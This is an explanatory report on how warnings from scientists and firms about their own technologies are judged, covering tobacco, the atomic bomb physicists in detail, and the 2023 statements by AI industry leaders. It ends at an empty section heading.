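# When Scientists and Industries Warn Publicly About Their Own Technology: Atomic Weapons, Gene Splicing, CFCs, Gain-of-Function Research and AI

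## What is a warning about one's own technology, and why is it hard to judge?

Outsiders usually discover the dangers of a technology, and its makers dispute the findings for as long as they can. On a few occasions since the 1940s, though, scientists and companies have told the public that their own work could do great harm, and some have paused that work. Atomic physicists warned about the bomb after the Second World War, molecular biologists about gene splicing in 1974, and the heads of AI companies about AI in 2023. In every case, people have disputed the motives for the warning and whether to believe it.

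### The usual response

The American tobacco companies left an unusually full record of the ordinary reaction, because lawsuits later forced them to release their internal papers. Population studies and animal experiments published between 1950 and 1952 linked smoking to cancer, and the popular press reported the results. In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, sent telegrams to the heads of the other large firms, and on 14 December most of them met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Only Liggett stayed away. Its managers felt that "the proper procedure is to ignore the whole controversy", according to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003), a filing in a later fraud case.

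The others hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose president, John Hill, advised them against flat denial. Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton* reports that he thought the public would put a denial down to self-interest, and that demanding more science would serve the companies better. They took his advice, and on 4 January 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. In the text, reprinted in *TIRC Announced*, they told readers there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and promised money for research under an independent scientist. Time reported that week that the industry had organised "to nail down the facts".

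When the advertisement appeared, the companies had already documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a US Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court that summarizes what a trial judge found in 2006 and an appeals court upheld in 2009. The companies had also agreed that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its own brand was less risky than the others. They kept saying that the question was still open for more than forty years.

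Other industries have behaved in much the same way. In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) reviewed 68 publications and found eight industries, including alcohol, gambling, fossil fuels and pharmaceuticals, using the same five broad strategies to shape science in their favour. They searched for publications about corporate influence on science, so the review cannot show what share of all industries act this way. Many writers call these methods the tobacco playbook, but the name may be misleading, since the sugar industry invented many of them first, according to *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025).

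### What counts as a self-incriminating warning

In a self-incriminating warning, people who make or study a technology say publicly that it is dangerous. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, who linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, do not meet this definition because cigarettes were not their product. Tobacco company researchers who listed carcinogens in smoke do not meet it either, because the public could not read what they wrote.

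Philip Morris does meet it from 1999 on, when the company admitted that smoking causes cancer, according to the Corporate Research Project's *Altria and Philip Morris International*. Philip Morris had been among the firms that sued the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop it regulating cigarettes, but from 2000 it lobbied for FDA regulation. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, concluded from the company's internal documents that managers wanted to repair a public image that was hurting the share price, the company's political influence and staff morale. Managers also hoped regulation would improve their position in court. The company's market research had found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris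 pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). Someone who saw only the public record could have taken the company's support for regulation as a change of heart.

So the admission was true, the request for regulation was real, and both suited the company. This mix of truth and self-interest makes such warnings hard to judge. A listener wants to know both whether the danger exists and whether the speaker is sincere, and answering one question does not settle the other. A company may be right about a danger even if it warns out of self-interest, and sincerity does not keep a scientist from being mistaken.

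### Who warns, whom they tell, and whether they stop

Warners also differ in what they stand to lose. Scientists who fear the use of their work, as the atomic physicists did, have usually handed over control of it by the time they speak. Limits on atomic weapons would mainly have restricted armies and governments, and the physicists could have gone on doing physics. They risked offending the state. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the FBI and the House Un-American Activities Committee pursued the Federation of Atomic Scientists, the physicists' lobbying group, and smeared several members with selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies.

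When scientists ask for limits on their own experiments because they fear an accident in their laboratories, they lose time and may lose a discovery to a competitor who carries on. But a biologist who speaks early may get to help write the rules, and may well prefer rules drafted by colleagues to ones a legislature passes in anger after an outbreak.

Admitting a danger can be very expensive for firms that sell the product, because they may lose customers and shareholders or face lawsuits. But a firm can also benefit if its competitors find the new rules harder to meet. In some industries the danger even helps to sell the product. A warning that an AI system may one day outwit its makers also suggests to customers that it is clever, whereas a warning about carcinogens gives nobody a reason to buy cigarettes.

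It also matters whom the warners tell. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of nuclear weapons, which the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner had drafted. The public did not see it, and they wanted the government to act before Germany did. During the wartime bomb project some physicists worried that a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, they settled the matter among themselves and a few officials, and the public heard of it only years later. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, insisted in 1976 that ignition was impossible and that no such probability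 had ever existed.

AI Impacts looked at five episodes in which researchers considered whether their work might end in catastrophe, and concluded that scientists by default prefer to keep such discussions within their own community. The sample is small because the essay found only these few cases, but their details support the conclusion. In 1999, for example, Brookhaven National Laboratory commissioned a report on whether its new particle collider could destroy the Earth only after press stories had alarmed people. A private warning has one advantage as evidence, because a person who tells only a minister is not looking for applause or customers, but it has the disadvantage that nobody else can check it.

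Calling for a halt is also different from halting. A voluntary moratorium is a pause in some kind of work that the workers impose on themselves, without legal force. The biologists who asked for one in 1974 kept to it. In March 2023 a number of technology executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, none of them stopped work. They may have been hypocrites, or they may have thought that everybody should stop together and that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead, and the fact that they kept working is not enough to tell which.

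### The cases

This report draws on six cases. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged limits on it, first inside the government in 1945 and then, after Hiroshima, in public. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made in the laboratory by joining DNA from different organisms. The pause led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and to federal guidelines in 1976.

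The producers of CFCs are the weakest example here of people warning about their own technology. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, and they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Scientists outside the industry warned about them in 1974, and the industry resisted for twelve years before DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986. DuPont was conceding to other people's evidence, so it would be generous to call this a warning. The case still belongs here because a company asked for limits on a product it was selling at a profit, which Philip Morris did not do until 2000.

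In January 2012, influenza researchers paused their work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. In December 2024, a group of scientists, some of whom had been working towards the technology, warned against building mirror bacteria, which nobody could make yet. The molecules of these microbes would be mirror images of the natural ones. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, signed a public statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

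The AI companies' warnings have drawn the most suspicion. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares them with the tobacco firms' Plaza Hotel meeting. He argues that the tobacco firms asked for more evidence of a present harm, while the AI firms emphasize a future one, so that politicians spend less time on discrimination and deepfakes and believe that only the makers can control the technology. His evidence is mostly timing, since European politicians began to speak of extinction in 2023 and later weakened the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. He has no internal documents like those that incriminated the tobacco companies, and he thinks executives probably noticed how well the message worked rather than agreeing on it in secret.

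### Terms for judging a warning

Economists and lawyers have terms for problems like this one. One is "cheap talk", a statement the speaker can make without effort or sacrifice, whether or not it is true. For example, a lazy job applicant can write "hard-working" on a CV as easily as a diligent one, so an employer learns almost nothing from it.

A costly signal is an act that would be too costly for someone who did not mean it. A used-car dealer who promises to pay for every repair in the next two years is sending one, because the promise would ruin a dealer who knew his cars were bad. Spending money is not enough if an insincere person would spend it too. The cigarette makers paid more than $600 million into the Tobacco Institute, their joint lobbying body, and their research council spent tens of millions over forty years without, as PBS's *A Council of War* remarks, finding proof that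 smoking causes any illness. Insincere companies would have wanted exactly what that money bought, so spending it did not show that the cigarette makers were sincere.

A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker, so listeners tend to believe it. An example is a mechanic who tells a customer that the car needs no repair, and so loses the work. The idea explains why one tobacco company would threaten another over a safer cigarette. According to the US Department of Justice's 2003 filing, Liggett spent twelve years and $15 million on the XA, a cigarette that its own research showed to be much less carcinogenic, then dropped it after a competitor, Brown & Williamson, threatened the company's "very existence". Brown & Williamson feared that selling a safer cigarette would amount to an admission against the interest of every firm in the industry. But a statement that seems to be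 against the speaker's interest may not be, since the mechanic who loses a job today may keep the customer for twenty years.

Raising rivals' costs means gaining an advantage through rules that burden competitors more than oneself. Suppose a large bakery has already installed an expensive ventilation system and then asks the town to require one in every bakery. The air may well get cleaner, but two small bakeries may also close.

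Self-regulation means that the members of a field write and mostly enforce their own rules. A tennis club that sets its own rules of conduct and hears complaints against its members regulates itself, and often that is enough. Self-regulation can also be a way to avoid legal regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based tobacco company, as evidence that the industry knew voluntary marketing codes were ineffective and promoted them to head off binding rules. The Issues in Science and Technology essay concludes that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been sufficient.

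Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control. A restaurant inspector who eats free at the places he inspects, and hopes one of the owners will hire him when he retires, is close to being captured. Capture is harder to notice than self-regulation because the rules come from the government and look independent.

### Four questions

Each of the six cases raises the same four questions, the first of which is why the warners spoke out. Letters, minutes and memoirs can help answer this, but memoirs are written long after the events and flatter their authors, and most of the AI companies' internal records are still not public.

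Even if outsiders believed a warning at the time, that is poor evidence that the warners were sincere, since Time's reporter seems to have more or less believed the Frank Statement.

Regulations adopted after a warning may not have been caused by it. In the gene-splicing case, for instance, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held months of public hearings and in February 1977 adopted its own ordinance, which went beyond the federal guidelines that the scientists' conference had inspired.

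Outsiders can check what happened to the warners' standing, funding or market more easily than they can check motive, because grants, sales and careers leave records. But those records are easy to misread. A company that did well after its warning may have planned to, or it may have spoken up for other reasons and then adapted faster than its competitors. Telling which requires documents dated before the warning.

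## Why did the physicists who built the atomic bomb warn against it, and what did they change?

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about atomic bombs in 1933, before anyone knew whether they were possible. He had recently fled from the Nazis to England and was looking for a way to release the energy inside atoms. He realized that if a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, struck an atom and made it give off two neutrons, each of those could strike another atom, creating a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in this field share their results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

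The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, found from the participants' papers that Britain's leading physicists responded coolly to Szilard's proposal to keep work on a nuclear chain reaction secret. They thought the reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy in science and suspected, years before the bomb existed, that he wanted the patent for the money.

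### The attempt to stop publication

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split uranium, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, Szilard's chain reaction was possible. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely event, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the event would happen and taking precautions.

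On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the fission work in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", and said that physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publication. He promised to cable if they decided anything, but weeks passed without a cable. Meanwhile Fermi had written to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. The French assumed that the idea had been dropped and that Columbia was competing with them, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

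The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard had little doubt that night that "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy biography. On 15 March German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia.

That month Szilard and his friends worked out a scheme that protected credit for a discovery, the main thing a scientist loses by keeping quiet. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the editors would hold the papers back. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority. A group in Washington and two prominent British physicists promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along although he doubted that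 a bomb was feasible or that secrecy could work.

They still needed the French to agree. In early April Joliot's group cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported on neutrons that the Washington group had seen. Szilard cabled back that those neutrons came from a different and harmless effect. Joliot replied that he thought it best to publish. He wrote to Szilard later that month that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question.

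According to Weart, Joliot's colleagues later recalled other reasons for publishing. Joliot believed in the open fellowship of scientists. He and his group expected nuclear power stations long before bombs, and feared that if they lost the race to publish, they would also lose the money to develop the stations. They could hardly believe everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when its only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

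Joliot's group published again in April, estimating that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). This convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within weeks, scientists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, and the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. Szilard had failed to prevent publication, and the programmes he had feared began.

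Leo Szilard kept trying to keep fission research secret. In early 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also saw that withholding work did more harm to young physicists who had not yet made a name, and suggested a fund to compensate them. The government did not want to get involved. At a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

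In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of a route to plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb, without noticing its connection with fission. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. He asked them to send every fission paper to a committee he chaired, which would decide whether to print it or circulate it privately. He expected the withheld papers to appear later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks physicists were censoring all American fission research, with no government involvement and well before the United States entered the war. The moratorium was voluntary and applied only to publishing, so the research continued.

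The censorship may have mattered a good deal. Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress the figure, but a senior colleague overruled him. German physicists measured the same quantity wrongly, gave up on carbon and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study of Szilard by an AI safety institute, estimates that his efforts probably slowed the Germans somewhat, but that their programme lagged for other reasons anyway. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues, who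 noticed that fission papers were disappearing from the main American journal, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder.

### Why Szilard also asked for a bomb programme

In the summer of 1939, between the failed pact and the censorship, Szilard helped draft the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. Szilard still feared the bomb, but he could no longer keep the knowledge from Germany, and he feared that Hitler would have the weapon first. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), Szilard, Teller and Eugene Wigner, all Hungarian refugees, had originally gone to Einstein for help keeping uranium from the Belgian Congo out of German hands, because he knew the Queen of Belgium.

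Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, told the president that a chain reaction was almost certain in the near future and that bombs were "conceivable -- though much less certain". A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He recommended that the government secure a supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments that had so far depended on university budgets. He ended by hinting at German interest, noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines and that a senior official's son was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating the American work.

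Although the letter asked for money for the signers' own field, Szilard's later conduct fits his stated motive much better than a desire for funding. He began to oppose using the bomb in 1945, when Germany was collapsing and money was plentiful.

Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had less influence than its fame suggests. Wellerstein (2014), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *A bomb without Einstein?* that the Uranium Committee, which Roosevelt set up after receiving the letter, had concluded by early 1941 that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. The push to build one came from Britain, whose own committee judged the task much easier and sent a physicist to tell the Americans. Wellerstein thinks the outcome might not have been very different without the letter. The US government helped to inflate its importance after Hiroshima by inserting copies into its official account of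 the project, perhaps because few people would argue with a famous pacifist who had thought the bomb necessary. The letter kept its reputation, and the biologist Paul Berg studied it in 1974.

### The Franck Report

The Manhattan Project was the Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, and its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had built the first reactor. By the spring of 1945 work at the laboratory was slowing, and people there had time to think about what would follow. On 2 June Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Chicago work, briefed his staff on the conclusions of the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials advising on atomic policy under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The committee had already recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

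Seven scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, wrote a reply in about a week. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they described themselves as a small group of citizens who happened to know of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and they claimed no authority on national or international policy.

The physicists argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly. The basic science was common knowledge, and British scientists already knew most of the rest. Soviet scientists had understood the possibilities in 1940 and could retrace the American steps in a few years, even if the Americans tried to hide them. Buying up the world's uranium would not help, because a country covering a fifth of the earth's land was bound to have some. Other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American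 head start, and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The committee also argued that a bigger stockpile would not make the country safe. A rival who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and an attacker could hide bombs in American cities in advance. American industry and population were so concentrated that ten tons of atomic explosive might destroy the most important parts of both. Without an international agreement, the committee saw no defence except breaking up the big cities and scattering the factories, which it knew would be staggeringly difficult.

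The committee thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement needed, because other countries would not believe that a nation which had secretly built and suddenly used such an indiscriminate weapon wanted to abolish it. The members compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used. Polls showed that Americans disapproved of using gas even if it would shorten the war.

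They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. They accepted that the United States might still use it on Japan afterwards, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the other Allies and the public approved.

The committee then argued that if international control was hopeless, an early attack on Japan made even less sense, because the arms race would start as soon as the bomb's existence became known. America would do better to keep the bomb secret for some years while it moved to cheaper production methods and built up a stockpile. This argument gave even readers who cared only about American power a reason to wait. But it also weakened the case for the proposed demonstration, which would reveal the bomb just as surely as an attack. The committee admitted this, and also that without a demonstration Congress might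 stop funding the work and information might leak out anyway.

The committee suggested controlling atomic weapons by rationing uranium ore, or by allowing unlimited production and tracking every pound mined. It insisted on real inspection because no nation could stake its existence on trusting others to keep an agreement.

The Franck Report answered two objections its readers were likely to raise. The first was that taxpayers would want something for their money. The committee replied that the public would understand keeping a weapon for an extreme emergency, and that the plants could later serve peaceful purposes such as power production. The second was that scientists who had started the project now seemed reluctant to use its product. The committee replied that the scientists had started it because they feared Germany would build a bomb first.

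### The panel, the poll and the petition

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton added a cover note that identified the report's weakest point, which was that it did not count the lives that a quick end to the war would probably save. He also wrote that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

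A scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee took the opposite view. Its members were Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, reprints their main finding: "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, though they wanted the government to tell its allies first. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June and reaffirmed that the target should be a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

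The panel and Franck's committee disagreed partly because nobody could know whether Japan's leaders would have surrendered after seeing an explosion on an empty island. They also had different aims, since the panel was considering how to end the war and Franck's committee was mainly worried about a future war.

Compton then asked Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, to poll its scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes on five courses of action:

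| Course of action | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest with fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
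| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Either side can cite these numbers, since some 85 percent wanted something other than immediate full use, but 87 percent chose an option that eventually allowed it. The meaning of the result depends largely on what the voters understood by a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean almost anything from a blast over a harbour to an attack on a base. Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday, so the vote may have taken place on Thursday the 12th, before the first test explosion on the 16th.

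That spring Szilard had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass it to President Truman. Szilard then turned to a petition. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, the first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war and collected 59 signatures. Szilard softened it to win more support. In the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 others asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They warned that a nation that set the precedent of using it might have to answer for "opening the door to an era of devastation".

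At the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, another 67 people signed before the military stopped the petition, saying it implied that the project had a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and held it until August, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

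### When the public found out

None of these documents was a public warning when written. After Japan surrendered, the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, wrote to remind Szilard that the Espionage Act still applied.

The Franck Report came out in May 1946 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine the Chicago scientists had founded after the war. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report and now edited the *Bulletin*, had asked the Army to release it. By then the scientists were campaigning over a bill in Congress, and the officer who handled the request supposed they wanted to show they had seen the problems before the bombs fell. He may well have been right. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) compared the versions and found that the censors had cut several passages for political reasons. They had crossed out one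 sentence so thoroughly that he could not read it until 2014, when he worked from the original. In it, the scientists feared that a surprise attack might lead other nations to see America as a "nascent Germany".

Szilard's memorandum to Byrnes appeared in the *Bulletin* in December 1947, and the results of the Chicago poll followed in February 1948. The petition took longest to become public, and the archive copy of its cover letter (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*) has a declassification stamp from November 1961.

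These delays make the documents better evidence of what the writers believed. Writing a secret memorandum to a minister brings no public credit, and several of these writers had careers to lose. Publishing the same text a year later, during a campaign, is a more ordinary political act.

### The scientists' movement and the 1946 law

For two months after Hiroshima, most project scientists kept quiet at the War Department's request. They spoke out in October 1945, when the department backed the May–Johnson bill, which they thought would put nuclear research under military control and continue wartime secrecy. *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history thesis (Drueding, 2004), describes how people from every major project laboratory met in Washington by the end of that month and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Most were young, working researchers. Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton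 and Fermi, who already had influence with the government, did not join.

The members wanted civilian control of atomic energy at home and international control abroad. They spoke to citizens' groups, wrote for magazines, gave broadcasts and published a popular book, *One World or None*. Einstein chaired a committee that raised money for them.

The scientists largely won at home. The May–Johnson bill was dead by December 1945. In January 1946 Senator Brian McMahon introduced a bill much closer to what they wanted, and Truman signed it in August as the Atomic Energy Act. It gave the weapons programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead of the military. But Congress had toughened the bill during a spy scare, and the final law kept much of the secrecy, making whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone discovered them.

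In this fight the physicists were also defending their own interests, since researchers who want to publish, travel and choose their problems have good reason to prefer civilian control to military control. It's much harder to see how they would have benefited personally from their other goal, which would have placed their entire field under foreign inspectors.

### Why international control failed

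In March 1946 a group working for Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a public power official, proposed a plan for international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical ideas. The group doubted that inspectors alone could police national atomic industries, so it suggested that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Nations would keep only harmless activities, such as research with small reactors. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would notice and have perhaps a year before that government could make many bombs.

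Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Americans would give up their own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks first. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The commission adopted the American plan at the end of the year, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which left the plan without effect. The negotiations had stalled by 1948.

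Ross (2026), reviewing Wellerstein's book on Truman in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, counts the choice of Baruch among the president's missteps. A better envoy might have kept the talks going, but it is less clear that he could have secured an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and would have had to admit foreign inspectors to a closed country. The plan also asked Stalin to stop while only America had the bomb. Either way, the scientists had little influence over the outcome. Drueding observes that they concentrated on persuading the American public, whose support could not change foreign leaders' minds. AI companies have since used the Baruch Plan as an analogy for controlling their own technology.

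In December 1947, Szilard published an open letter in the *Bulletin*, *To Stalin*, suggesting how the Soviet leader might break the deadlock. He would have preferred to send it privately, but he did not have the permission he needed under a 1799 law that restricts private citizens' dealings with foreign governments.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 gave new urgency to the hydrogen bomb, an idea Teller had promoted since the war. It would use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme. The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against a crash programme.

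The committee opposed the hydrogen bomb for practical and moral reasons. Nobody yet had a workable design, and the effort would take materials away from ordinary atomic bombs. Most of the members also thought that such a weapon, with no limit to its power, might become an instrument of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it an evil thing in any light and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. In January 1950 Truman nevertheless ordered the work to continue. A few days later Hans Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly urged the country to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, though Bethe later helped to build it.

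Later events supported the committee's technical advice. The hydrogen bomb design discussed in 1949 did not work, and a successful one came only in 1951. But the hope that American restraint would prevent a Soviet hydrogen bomb was probably mistaken, because Soviet physicists had been working on one since before the committee met.

The commission later used Oppenheimer's advice against him. In December 1953 it suspended his security clearance, after a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that he was probably a Soviet agent. At a closed hearing the following spring, the commission's lawyers examined his communist friends and relatives in the 1930s, a false story he had told security officers during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood and trusted better. The hearing board found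 Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners upheld this four to one in June 1954, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. They cited his character and associations and did not mention his opposition to the hydrogen bomb among their reasons.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, US Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She concluded that the commission had broken its own rules and that the evidence of his loyalty had only grown stronger.

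### Guilt, naivety, disloyalty or ambition

The people who heard the warnings talked about the character of the scientists who gave them and seldom disputed what they said. Byrnes recalled in his memoirs that Szilard's manner and desire to take part in making policy had made a bad impression on him, and he saw the warning as a bid for influence.

Groves suspected disloyalty. While the petition was circulating, he tried to catch Szilard breaking secrecy rules and wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995) transcribes Cherwell's reply, which did not help Groves. Cherwell wrote that Szilard had been careful about security "to the point of brusqueness" and had mostly talked about preventing an arms race. He added that Szilard had "rather a bee in his bonnet"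 about such things and that he himself had not taken the conversation very seriously.

Truman thought the physicists were acting out of guilt. Oppenheimer told him in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman later complained to Acheson about a "cry-baby" scientist. Oppenheimer encouraged this reading in 1947 by saying that the physicists "have known sin". In 1965 he explained that he had meant the sin of pride, "the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man". He gave this explanation eighteen years after the remark, so it deserves some caution, but it does admit to the presumption that Byrnes had complained of.

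The FBI was looking for communists, and scientists who wanted to share control of the bomb with Moscow were easy to suspect. The newspapers were friendlier, at least at first. *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* described the "astonishing and challenging facts" in Szilard's Senate testimony, including his estimate that dispersing American industry would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year.

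### What the warners lost and what physics gained

Szilard fared fairly well. The junior people who had signed his petition had less protection. Few of them worked in the weapons industry after the war, because many could not get clearance and others did not want to make weapons. The archive also holds two Army lists that sort the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed it, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, though the lists alone don't prove it.

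Members of the federation fared worse as the Cold War set in. Edward Condon, a physicist who headed the National Bureau of Standards, faced years of accusations from the House Un-American Activities Committee, which never proved anything against him. Time reported that the attack had helped scare other scientists away from government jobs. The movement became cautious, and members circulated memos telling one another to keep political opinions apart from scientific facts. One of its organisations dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, in 1946, and Drueding concludes from FBI files that the aim was to remove possible communist influence. By 1950 money troubles and politics had all but ended the movement.

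Physics as a whole prospered in the same years. Before the war, most American physicists depended on university budgets and private foundations. By about 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces supplied nearly all the federal money for university physics, and the number of new physics doctorates each year had roughly tripled. A cynic might conclude that warning the world about the power of physics helped promote the field.

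The warnings probably did not bring in that money, though. Hiroshima had already shown the power of physics, and the government paid because it wanted more and better weapons, which the warners were trying to limit. The money and influence went mostly to people other than the warners. Lawrence, who had supported military use of the bomb, and Teller, who wanted the hydrogen bomb, got a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Still, the warners did not ask for their field to shrink. Even the Franck committee wanted controls that left as much freedom as possible for peaceful nuclear work.

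### How much difference did they make?

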